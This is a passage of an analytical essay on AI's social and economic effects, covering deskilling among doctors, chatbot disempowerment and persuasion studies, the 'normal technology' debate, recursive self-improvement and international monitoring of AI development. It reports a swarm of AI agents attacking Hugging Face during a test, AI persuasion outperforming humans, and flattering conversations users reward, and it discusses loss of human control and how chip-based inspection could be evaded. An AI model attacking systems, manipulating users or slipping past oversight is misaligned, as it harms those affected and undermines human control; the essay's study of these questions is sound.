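Experienced professionals may be vulnerable too. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began using AI to help find growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found such growths in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. HMP Global Learning Network reports a margin of error that puts the true fall between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

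The doctors thus found growths in about six fewer of every 100 patients they examined without AI. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed at the same time. It covered only a few months, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have recovered their skill with practice. Scimex notes that many trials have found higher detection rates when doctors use AI. Patients may therefore be better off as long as their doctors have the software, but worse off than before it arrived if their hospital loses access to it.

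### Letting AI decide and persuade

People can hand over decisions as well as tasks. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. They looked for conversations that might lead users to believe false things, adopt values that are not their own or act against their values. In one pattern, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges, and seemed to send them with few changes. A few users, including one who said "it wasn't me", later regretted messages that Claude had written for them.

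Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If the rate were one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 50,000 such cases daily. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe risks, so training models to please users could make the problem worse.

Sharma and colleagues could rarely see what users did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. Risky conversations became more common in the feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, but different kinds of people may have begun sending feedback.

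Companies or governments could also use AI to make people content with whatever suits those in power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026 preprint, since revised) tested how well AI persuades people in written conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation about something else did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

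In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants were bad at recognising false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones.

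When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the debaters and other human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. After about four and a half months, AI had no detectable effect on new donations either. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's outlook permanently. The experiments cannot show what years of daily conversation would do, and participants were paid to pay attention, unlike most people who scroll past a political message.

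### Earlier panics over new media

People have long worried about new media. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells the story of a king who fears that writing will make people forgetful. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films. The psychologist Amy Orben uses Preston's study in "The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics" (2020) to show how such fears recur.

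In Orben's account, a new medium spreads among young people and alarms their parents. Politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory of how media affect people. Before they have good evidence, another technology arrives and public attention moves on, as it did from radio to television and then to video games and social media.

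This history is a good reason to distrust early reports of mass addiction, including addiction to AI companions. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* finds that researchers have documented dependence and displacement in some groups of users but have not yet measured how much harm AI causes across a population. Orben argues that the cycle prevents anyone from finding out in time which new media are harmful, but she does not claim that they are harmless.

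Past panics are also weaker evidence against a desired dystopia than they seem. The king in Plato's story was probably right that people who can write things down memorise less. We don't mind, because the benefits of writing far outweigh that loss, but we also judge it as people who grew up with it. The inhabitants of a desired dystopia would be just as sure that earlier critics had been wrong, so their confidence would prove little. However, a theory that explains away everyone's satisfaction is very hard to refute.

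### Telling adaptation from harm

Calling a life dystopian when the people living it want it overrides their judgment. A widower who prefers evenings with an AI companion to dating may know exactly what he is giving up. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to live differently. Critics of other people's pleasures have also often mistaken a change of taste for a loss of value.

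The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation may learn to want only what they can get, so their contentment does not prove that they live well. But anyone could use this argument to dismiss preferences they dislike, so critics need evidence of harm that does not depend on their own tastes.

Sharma and colleagues see disempowerment only where people lose touch with reality or with their own values. They point out that sailors who switched from the stars to satellite navigation lost a skill but kept control of their lives. Relying on someone else's judgment can be reasonable too. On this view, someone who lets AI plan every meal has adapted, but someone who can no longer decide whether to forgive a friend without asking AI may have lost something important.

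One useful sign of harm is wanting something more while enjoying it less, as some participants in the British trial did. Another is regret after comparing life with and without it. People who gave up AI for two weeks later reported using it less than the control group, which suggests that some preferred the change. But among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was not statistically significant.

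It also matters whether people can reverse their choice. Mill made an exception for someone who sells himself into slavery, because that choice ends his freedom to make any others. A student who relied too much on a chatbot can relearn algebra next term, but a hospital where no doctor had worked without AI would have nobody to teach its doctors how, even if they all wanted to learn.

Comparing life with and without AI will become harder as AI spreads. Zhao and colleagues note that fewer people have never used it, which is one reason they studied what happens when users stop. Their method works well for adults who remember life without AI. People who had relied on it since childhood would have no earlier habits or friendships to return to, so they might learn from two weeks without it only how much they depended on it.

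## Is AI different enough from earlier technologies to make history a poor guide?

Electric motors reached American factories in the 1880s but took about forty years to raise productivity much. If AI spreads much faster than electric motors did, or takes over kinds of work that no earlier machine could do, the reassuring cases from the past may not apply.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as other general-purpose technologies did, while people stay in control of it. They object to treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act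 on its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps from a discovery to its effect on society, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it, such as a program that helps people write code. Individuals then learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt.

Suppose a new model passes a law exam in January. A company might need a year to turn it into a research tool that does not invent cases. Lawyers would then have to learn when to trust it, and a firm that bills by the hour would have to change how it charges. A better exam score would not speed up those last two changes. Prospect gives two real examples from Narayanan and Kapoor's work. Hospital software for predicting sepsis often failed in use, and self-driving cars took much longer than expected because so many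 unusual situations arise on the road.

Carvalho pointed to ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months as a sign of how fast AI is spreading. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". The figure counts people who tried a new app out of curiosity, and a year later the total had apparently reached only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of free users and fewer than 7% of paying customers used them on a given day, according to O'Reilly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

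Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI feels faster than earlier technologies, and they no longer dismiss the feeling as a bias. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for cheaper computers and faster connections, and they learned to use it in the meantime. New AI capabilities reach everyone on the same day, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to. Vinsel told a meeting of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

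The thesis is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor describe its core as almost tautological, and think neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. But they also made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues count somewhat against the prediction about persuasion, though the donations were only pence and AI's advantage seemed to come from writing more than people could.

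### How electricity changed the factory

The model case for slow adoption comes from the economist Paul David. In the 1980s companies were buying many computers, yet productivity growth was disappointingly slow. David (1990) argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electricity had once presented the same puzzle. Thomas Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, but by the end of the century only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

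In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. The machines had to stand close to the shafts, even if the work called for a different order. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Buteau writes in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that this brought almost no measurable gain.

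The gain came when each machine got its own small motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts, so companies could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that the new layout saved capital as well as labour.

Beger's *The Installation Trap* reports figures that show the delay. Electric motors supplied 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and 53% in 1919, but productivity growth hardly changed in those twenty years. In the following decade it reached 5.3% a year. Owners often had good reason to wait, because a steam-era building that still worked could be worth keeping until it wore out.

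A company that gives every employee a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. But a company can reorganise its software without putting up a new building, and AI can help plan the reorganisation. Other obstacles, such as liability and professional licensing, could last longer. Electrification is therefore good evidence that AI's effects will lag behind its capabilities, but poor evidence of how long the lag will be. Early results can also mislead, since someone who studied factory productivity in 1915 could have concluded that electricity mattered little.

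### What might make AI different

Carvalho doubts that earlier technologies were "normal" in any reassuring sense, because farming and industry changed people's bodies, moral intuitions and gods. He also lists four features that distinguish AI from earlier automation.

When machines took over manual work, people moved up to cognitive tasks. AI automates those too, and Carvalho fears that there may be "no more rungs left on the cognitive ladder". AI is also general, in that it can do many kinds of cognitive tasks. An equally general machine for physical work would be a mobile robot able to do most jobs in a house or factory, and the industrial revolution produced nothing close to it.

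The third feature is global scale. A company can supply AI anywhere through the internet, so a few firms in California and China could control much of the world's cognitive labour. The fourth is AI's importance to national security. Governments took control of factories mainly during major wars, as when Henry Ford's plants made bombers. Carvalho expects governments to have a closer and more permanent relationship with AI companies, because their systems could run weapons or help invent new ones.

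Some writers add a fifth feature, that AI can speed up its own development. The five features threaten different historical patterns.

| Feature of AI | Pattern it threatens | What could preserve the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| It does cognitive work | New work replaces old work | Physical work, and customers who want to deal with people |
| It is general | New work replaces old work, and living standards eventually rise | Essential tasks that AI cannot do |
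| It works on a global scale | Technologies spread slowly, and living standards rise | Slow reorganisation, and taxes where people use AI |
| It matters for national security | People gain political influence as their work becomes more valuable | Elections, and armies that still need soldiers |
| It speeds up its own development | Technologies spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt | Delays outside AI companies |

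AI's global scale threatens living standards because a country could lose wages while the profits go abroad. If a British call centre moves its work to an American AI system, it stops paying British staff, and the British government may find it hard to tax the American company.

None of the first four features is entirely new. Electricity was also a general-purpose technology, and software companies already sold worldwide. Aircraft and nuclear power had great military value. Even cognitive work has been automated before, when machines replaced the people employed as "computers" to do calculations. The case that AI differs from earlier technologies depends on how far it takes each feature and on their combination. Carvalho himself accepts that AI progress may slow down and that this time may be no different.

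In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can cover the full range of human abilities. If a model lacks a skill, a company can pay people to record themselves using it and train the next model on the recordings. This could plausibly automate many tasks, but the argument leaves out the time that organisations need to change. How long the labour market takes to adjust depends mostly on diffusion, even if where it ends up depends mostly on whether AI can match all human abilities.

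Slow diffusion also does not protect against every danger. A bank might take ten years to rebuild its work around AI, while a criminal could use the same model against it next week. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the normal-technology account of jobs but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Their case for optimism about misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can prepare well enough.

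### Can AI speed up its own development?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Clark (2026) wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 458*, that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. Steam engines also helped people make better steam engines, for instance by pumping water out of coal mines, but engineers still had to design each new version.

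Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any additional researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is how much algorithms improve as research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. When algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, a model gains roughly 6.5 points on the index. That leaves the research gain, and the condition holds if it exceeds

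1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

So each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research that much more productive.

The actual gain seems smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's own staff said Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point.

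At 9% the product of the three quantities is about 0.6, so each improvement leads to a smaller one. A first gain of 10% leads to a second of about 6%, then 3.6%, then 2.2%. If the product were 1.2, the gains would grow from 10% to 12% and then 14.4%, and progress would accelerate without outside help.

The 9% is a rough guess. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In another survey, by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would imply only about 4% per point. However, the return has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

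In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. These findings are compatible because even if AI did a quarter of the work instantly, the rest would take as long as before, and research would be only a third faster overall.

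Similar limits could turn an acceleration into a short spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, so AI that proposed many more ideas would be of limited use if there were no spare machines to test them on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

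*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research it makes possible, along with the tendency for further improvements to become harder as AI advances. A strong feedback loop with a two-year delay would leave much more time to respond than an equally strong one with a two-month delay.

Rapid progress in AI research might also stay limited to a few fields. A computer can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, but it may take years to find out whether a new way of teaching children works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect acceleration in fields such as software and mathematics before it reaches the wider economy. If they are right, the first signs of a loop would appear inside AI companies, and most workplaces might change little at first.

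Narayanan and Kapoor go further and doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because AI cannot remove external obstacles, such as the time a clinical trial takes, by improving its own design. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. In the keynote lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". This is a large exception, because their critics expect a discontinuity.

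### Capabilities and adoption in 2026

The newest figures show AI's abilities growing much faster than its use. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In METR's 2026 figures, the time horizon was about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which came out about a year later.

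METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The tasks also come mostly from software and have results that are easy to score, unlike much office work. And if a system completes a two-day job half of the time, someone still has to check whether each attempt succeeded. The time horizon is strong evidence that AI is improving quickly at well-defined technical work, but much weaker evidence of how many jobs AI could take over.

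Firms have adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the economist Alex Tabarrok and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discussed in August 2026. That is about 6 percentage points a year. In factories, electricity's share of mechanical power rose by an average of 2.4 points a year between 1899 and 1919. The comparison is crude, because a firm can count as an AI user after one department tries a chatbot, whereas the electricity figures measure how much of the factories' power was electric. Still, it is no reason to think that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did.

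Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

AI's effects may also differ widely between rich and poor countries. The Indian Express' *The AI challenge* (2026) reports a World Bank estimate that generative AI could readily automate 14.2% of existing jobs in high-income countries but only 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. Even an excellent model changes little where people lack electricity, internet connections or training.

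These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the present. They are weaker evidence about a future in which AI could run a whole department without supervision, because nobody has yet been able to adopt such a system. A firm may put off a difficult reorganisation for years if it would save 5% of its costs, but it has a much stronger reason to hurry if it would save 60%.

### Which past cases should we compare AI with?

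A forecast based on history depends on its reference class, the set of past cases it uses. An insurer estimating a 20-year-old motorcyclist's accident risk gets one answer from the records of all 20-year-olds and another from those of all motorcyclists. AI also belongs to several reference classes, and they lead to very different forecasts.

If AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the computer, we should expect decades of adjustment, losses for some workers and moderate economic growth. If it is more like the adoption of farming or industrialization, which changed how nearly everyone lived and worked, we should expect a much larger change in growth and perhaps generations of hardship.

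Some writers prefer a third comparison, the arrival of a more capable species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas' survival now depends largely on what humans decide, even though gorillas never lost a war with them. If the comparison holds, we would expect humans to lose control to AI even if the economy did well. It is also the weakest of the three comparisons, because companies build AI systems and can test and change them, while species evolved without a designer.

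Someone who is unsure can give each class a weight. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the weights are 80% for general-purpose technologies, 15% for revolutions like farming and 5% for a more capable species, and that the chances of a lasting dystopia in the three cases are 1%, 10% and 50%:

0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.8%

More than half of the total comes from the class weighted at only 5%. So two people who agree that AI is probably like electricity can still disagree widely about the danger.

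Slow effects do not settle which class of earlier technologies AI should be compared with. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objects to their inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impact will be gradual. Farming took thousands of years to spread in many regions, yet it transformed human life more than electricity did.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they are describing a chain of causes, in which the benefits and harms of AI arise when people put it to use, rather than sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. This is a better way to use history than counting resemblances, because it lets us ask whether each cause still applies. Hospitals need to reorganise to use AI, just as they did to use computers. In industrial Britain, new machines needed human workers to operate them, which helped to raise wages, but AI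 may not need such workers.

### Does long-run growth point to an explosion?

The choice between the first two classes matters most for economic growth. In "Economics of the Singularity" (2008), Hanson divides human history into periods of roughly steady growth. The economy of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years, that of farmers about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Farming sped up growth more than 250-fold, and industry sped it up another 60-fold. If another transition had an effect in that range, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months.

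In "Modeling the Human Trajectory" (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a smooth curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC instead of dividing history into separate periods. His equation allowed the growth rate to rise as the economy grows. If the first doubling of output takes 1,000 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. Roodman's median projection had output becoming infinite in 2047. He did not believe this could literally happen, but took it as a sign that the economy may not be as stable as it looks.

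Such curves have a plausible explanation. For most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The loop broke when people in rich countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more computers, which could produce more ideas.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questions the evidence in "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" (2020). Most figures for output and population before modern times are little more than guesses, so it is hard to tell a steady acceleration over ten thousand years from a long period of slow growth followed by one exceptional event, the industrial revolution. World growth has also not accelerated since the mid-twentieth century, and in recent decades it has been slower than Roodman's own model predicted.

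Garfinkel's critique greatly weakens any forecast that only extends the curve. Hanson's version has a similar weakness, since it predicts the size of a third transition from only two earlier ones. But the critique does not rule out rapid growth from AI. It shifts the argument from ancient output figures to measurements of the loop itself, such as those Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish. The old data are still a reason not to treat growth of 2% or 3% a year as a law of nature, because for most of history it would have seemed impossibly fast.

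### Do survivors always see a record of success?

Bostrom's objection to the Panglossian view is that survivors would see a record of success however rare success was. The same objection applies to some of the reassurance that people take from history.

Imagine a million planets with life. In one version of the story, 900,000 of them eventually produce people who study history. In the other, disasters end life early on all but one. The historians in both versions find an unbroken record of survival, and those on the single lucky planet might conclude that life is very robust. Their record alone cannot tell them which version is true. (Philosophers disagree about how far this goes. Some argue that we should favour the first version simply because it contains many more people who could be us.)

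The objection is strong for disasters that leave no observers. The fact that humans have not gone extinct is therefore weak evidence that extinction is unlikely. The objection also applies to near misses, such as nuclear crises, to the extent that a worse outcome would have killed the people who now study them.

Survivorship bias does not apply to most of the harms people fear from automation. If new machines usually left countries without work, historians there would have survived to write about it. We know about the handloom weavers and the children who died in industrial towns because such harms left plenty of witnesses. The record of new work replacing old work is therefore real evidence, although it comes from machines that could do only some of what people do.

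Dystopia falls between these cases. People would survive under a permanent world dictatorship and could observe it, so the fact that none exists is some evidence about how likely one is. But it is weak evidence about AI, because no earlier ruler could reach the whole world or watch everyone in it.

Reassuring histories of technology can also leave out local failures. Most economic histories concentrate on countries that became rich. Colonised peoples encountered industrial technology too, often as used by those who took their land, but economists seldom count their experience when calculating how well earlier transitions turned out. Including it would make the average outcome look worse, though it would not show that AI will end the same way.

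## Can societies hold back a technology that competition rewards?

If AI is changing work and politics faster than institutions can adapt, one response is to slow it down. A firm or state that slows down alone usually loses ground to rivals, so Assadi thinks people could choose their future only with a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage. Yet people have held back useful or powerful technologies before, with very different results.

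### Four attempts at restraint

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Human reproductive cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage given up | Small: cheap coolants and spray propellants | Very large: protection against attack | Uncertain: germs are hard to control in war | Small: one more way to have a child |
| Detecting cheats | Fairly easy: the gases show up in the air | Possible: bombs need rare materials and large plants | Very hard: the same equipment makes vaccines | Hard: a small laboratory would be enough |
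| Actors | A few large producers | Dozens of states with the necessary industry | Any state with a vaccine industry | Many clinics and scientists |
| Substitutes | Other chemicals, within years | An ally's protection, conventional forces | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Fertility treatment, donors, adoption |
| Outcome | Almost complete phase-out | Nine nuclear states in 2025 | A secret Soviet programme lasting about two decades | No confirmed case |

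In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut CFC production. They later agreed to phase CFCs out, and every country eventually joined the agreement.

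The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because it changed what each country stood to gain. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the switch. Large producers such as DuPont could also hope to sell the replacements. Scientists were also able to detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

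Nuclear weapons offer a large military advantage. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promised not to build any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. American protection gave West Germany and Japan a substitute for their own bombs. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, North Korea left it, and Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991. The treaty probably helped to slow the spread of the bomb, but the five states it recognised as nuclear powers have kept their weapons.

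The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Other governments learned much of what they know about the programme from defectors.

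Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many countries then banned the cloning of human babies, although the United States has no federal ban and a 2005 United Nations declaration is not binding. The temptation to clone babies was weak because cloning was dangerous (Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts) and offered little to most parents. Restraint might have failed if the temptation had been stronger. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls, despite wide agreement among scientists that nobody should yet do so.

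### What made restraint easier?

Restraint was most complete where the technology offered a small advantage and substitutes existed, though four cases are too few to show how much each condition mattered. A small advantage did not guarantee restraint. The Soviet Union had little need for germ weapons because it had thousands of nuclear ones, but it still cheated when it expected not to be caught.

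The more a state can gain by breaking an agreement, the better inspection must be to deter it. Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if others catch it. It benefits on average from cheating only if the chance of detection is below 20%. If the gain is 100, it benefits as long as that chance is below about 71%.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, looks for more such cases. The group defines a resisted temptation as one in which somebody could expect substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would fall mainly on others. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three studies by AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger, on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers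 to test a vaccine.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list of cases, puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But most of that value would go to the world as a whole. A country that declines to cool the planet does not fall behind one that does, because both get the cooler climate, but it might fall far behind if it declined to use AI in its factories or its army.

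The list also includes only successes, so it can show that restraint is possible but not how often it works. Some of the technologies may still be adopted if they become cheaper or someone needs them badly enough. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argued in their 2025 essay "The future of AI is already written" that people do not hold out for long against a technology with overwhelming economic or military advantages. Nuclear weapons partly support this view, since the most powerful states built them. But in Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston considers such claims misleading and sees them as the latest version of an old belief that technology develops regardless of what people want.

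Many states could have built nuclear weapons, which would have been enormously valuable to them, and chose not to. Their choice is the best evidence that competition doesn't make the spread of a technology inevitable. But their restraint took decades of inspections, alliances and threats, and it began after five states already had the bomb.

### Could inspectors monitor AI?

AI resembles nuclear weapons more than CFCs in how large an advantage it gives those who have it. Narrow systems can replace general ones for some uses, such as reading hospital scans, but they would not satisfy a government that fears a rival's general system. The number of actors is more favourable to restraint, because only a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most advanced models.

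Those companies also need equipment that is hard to hide. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and chipmakers need machines from one Dutch company, ASML, to make the most advanced ones. A large computing facility uses as much electricity as a town, so satellite images and power records can reveal it. Inspectors could therefore count chips and visit the largest sites, much as nuclear inspectors visit enrichment plants.

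Inspectors cannot tell what a building is being used for just by seeing it, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, much as the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. In "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training, which inspectors could later use to check how the owner had trained it. This would work only if owners could not tamper with the chips or keep a secret stock of others.

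Any limit based on chips would weaken as training algorithms became more efficient. Suppose that training a model takes three months on 30,000 chips, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, roughly the recent rate according to Cunningham and colleagues. A developer could then train an equally capable model in the same time on 10,000 chips after one year, about 1,100 after three and about 120 after five. Inspectors can find 30,000 chips, but they would have more trouble finding 120, which would fit in a single room.

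A temporary slowdown at the frontier is much easier to enforce than a permanent ban on a particular level of ability, because the newest models would need the largest facilities, at least for some years, while older abilities would spread to smaller ones. A slowdown could give societies time to prepare for those abilities, but it could not permanently prevent their spread.

Regulators also cannot use chip counts to enforce a rule about how a company uses a model it has already trained. For that, outsiders would have to work inside the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI made the same commitment, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second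 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company has fully kept it, because both have trade secrets to protect.

METR, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, reported that the pace of the company's progress in AI capabilities had almost doubled within a year, mainly because it was using its own AI, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. If an American evaluator cannot publish what it finds at a company that invited it in, Chinese inspectors would presumably learn much less there, and American inspectors would face the same problem in China.

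### What companies and governments said in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. By June it was asking for a way to pause together with others. It wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). The two positions are consistent if the company thinks pausing alone would only let a competitor take its place.

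In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It said that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). Amodei took up the phrase in September. His two main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed outside evaluators in every leading company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

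Later that month, the White House and leading technology companies agreed on a voluntary accord. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, the accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants legislation, whereas OpenAI's plan relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role.

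Leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which relays an Axios report. But Google has not visibly slowed down. It had released four new Gemini models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan.

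The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Each government published its own version of the agreement, with Washington calling the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calling it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

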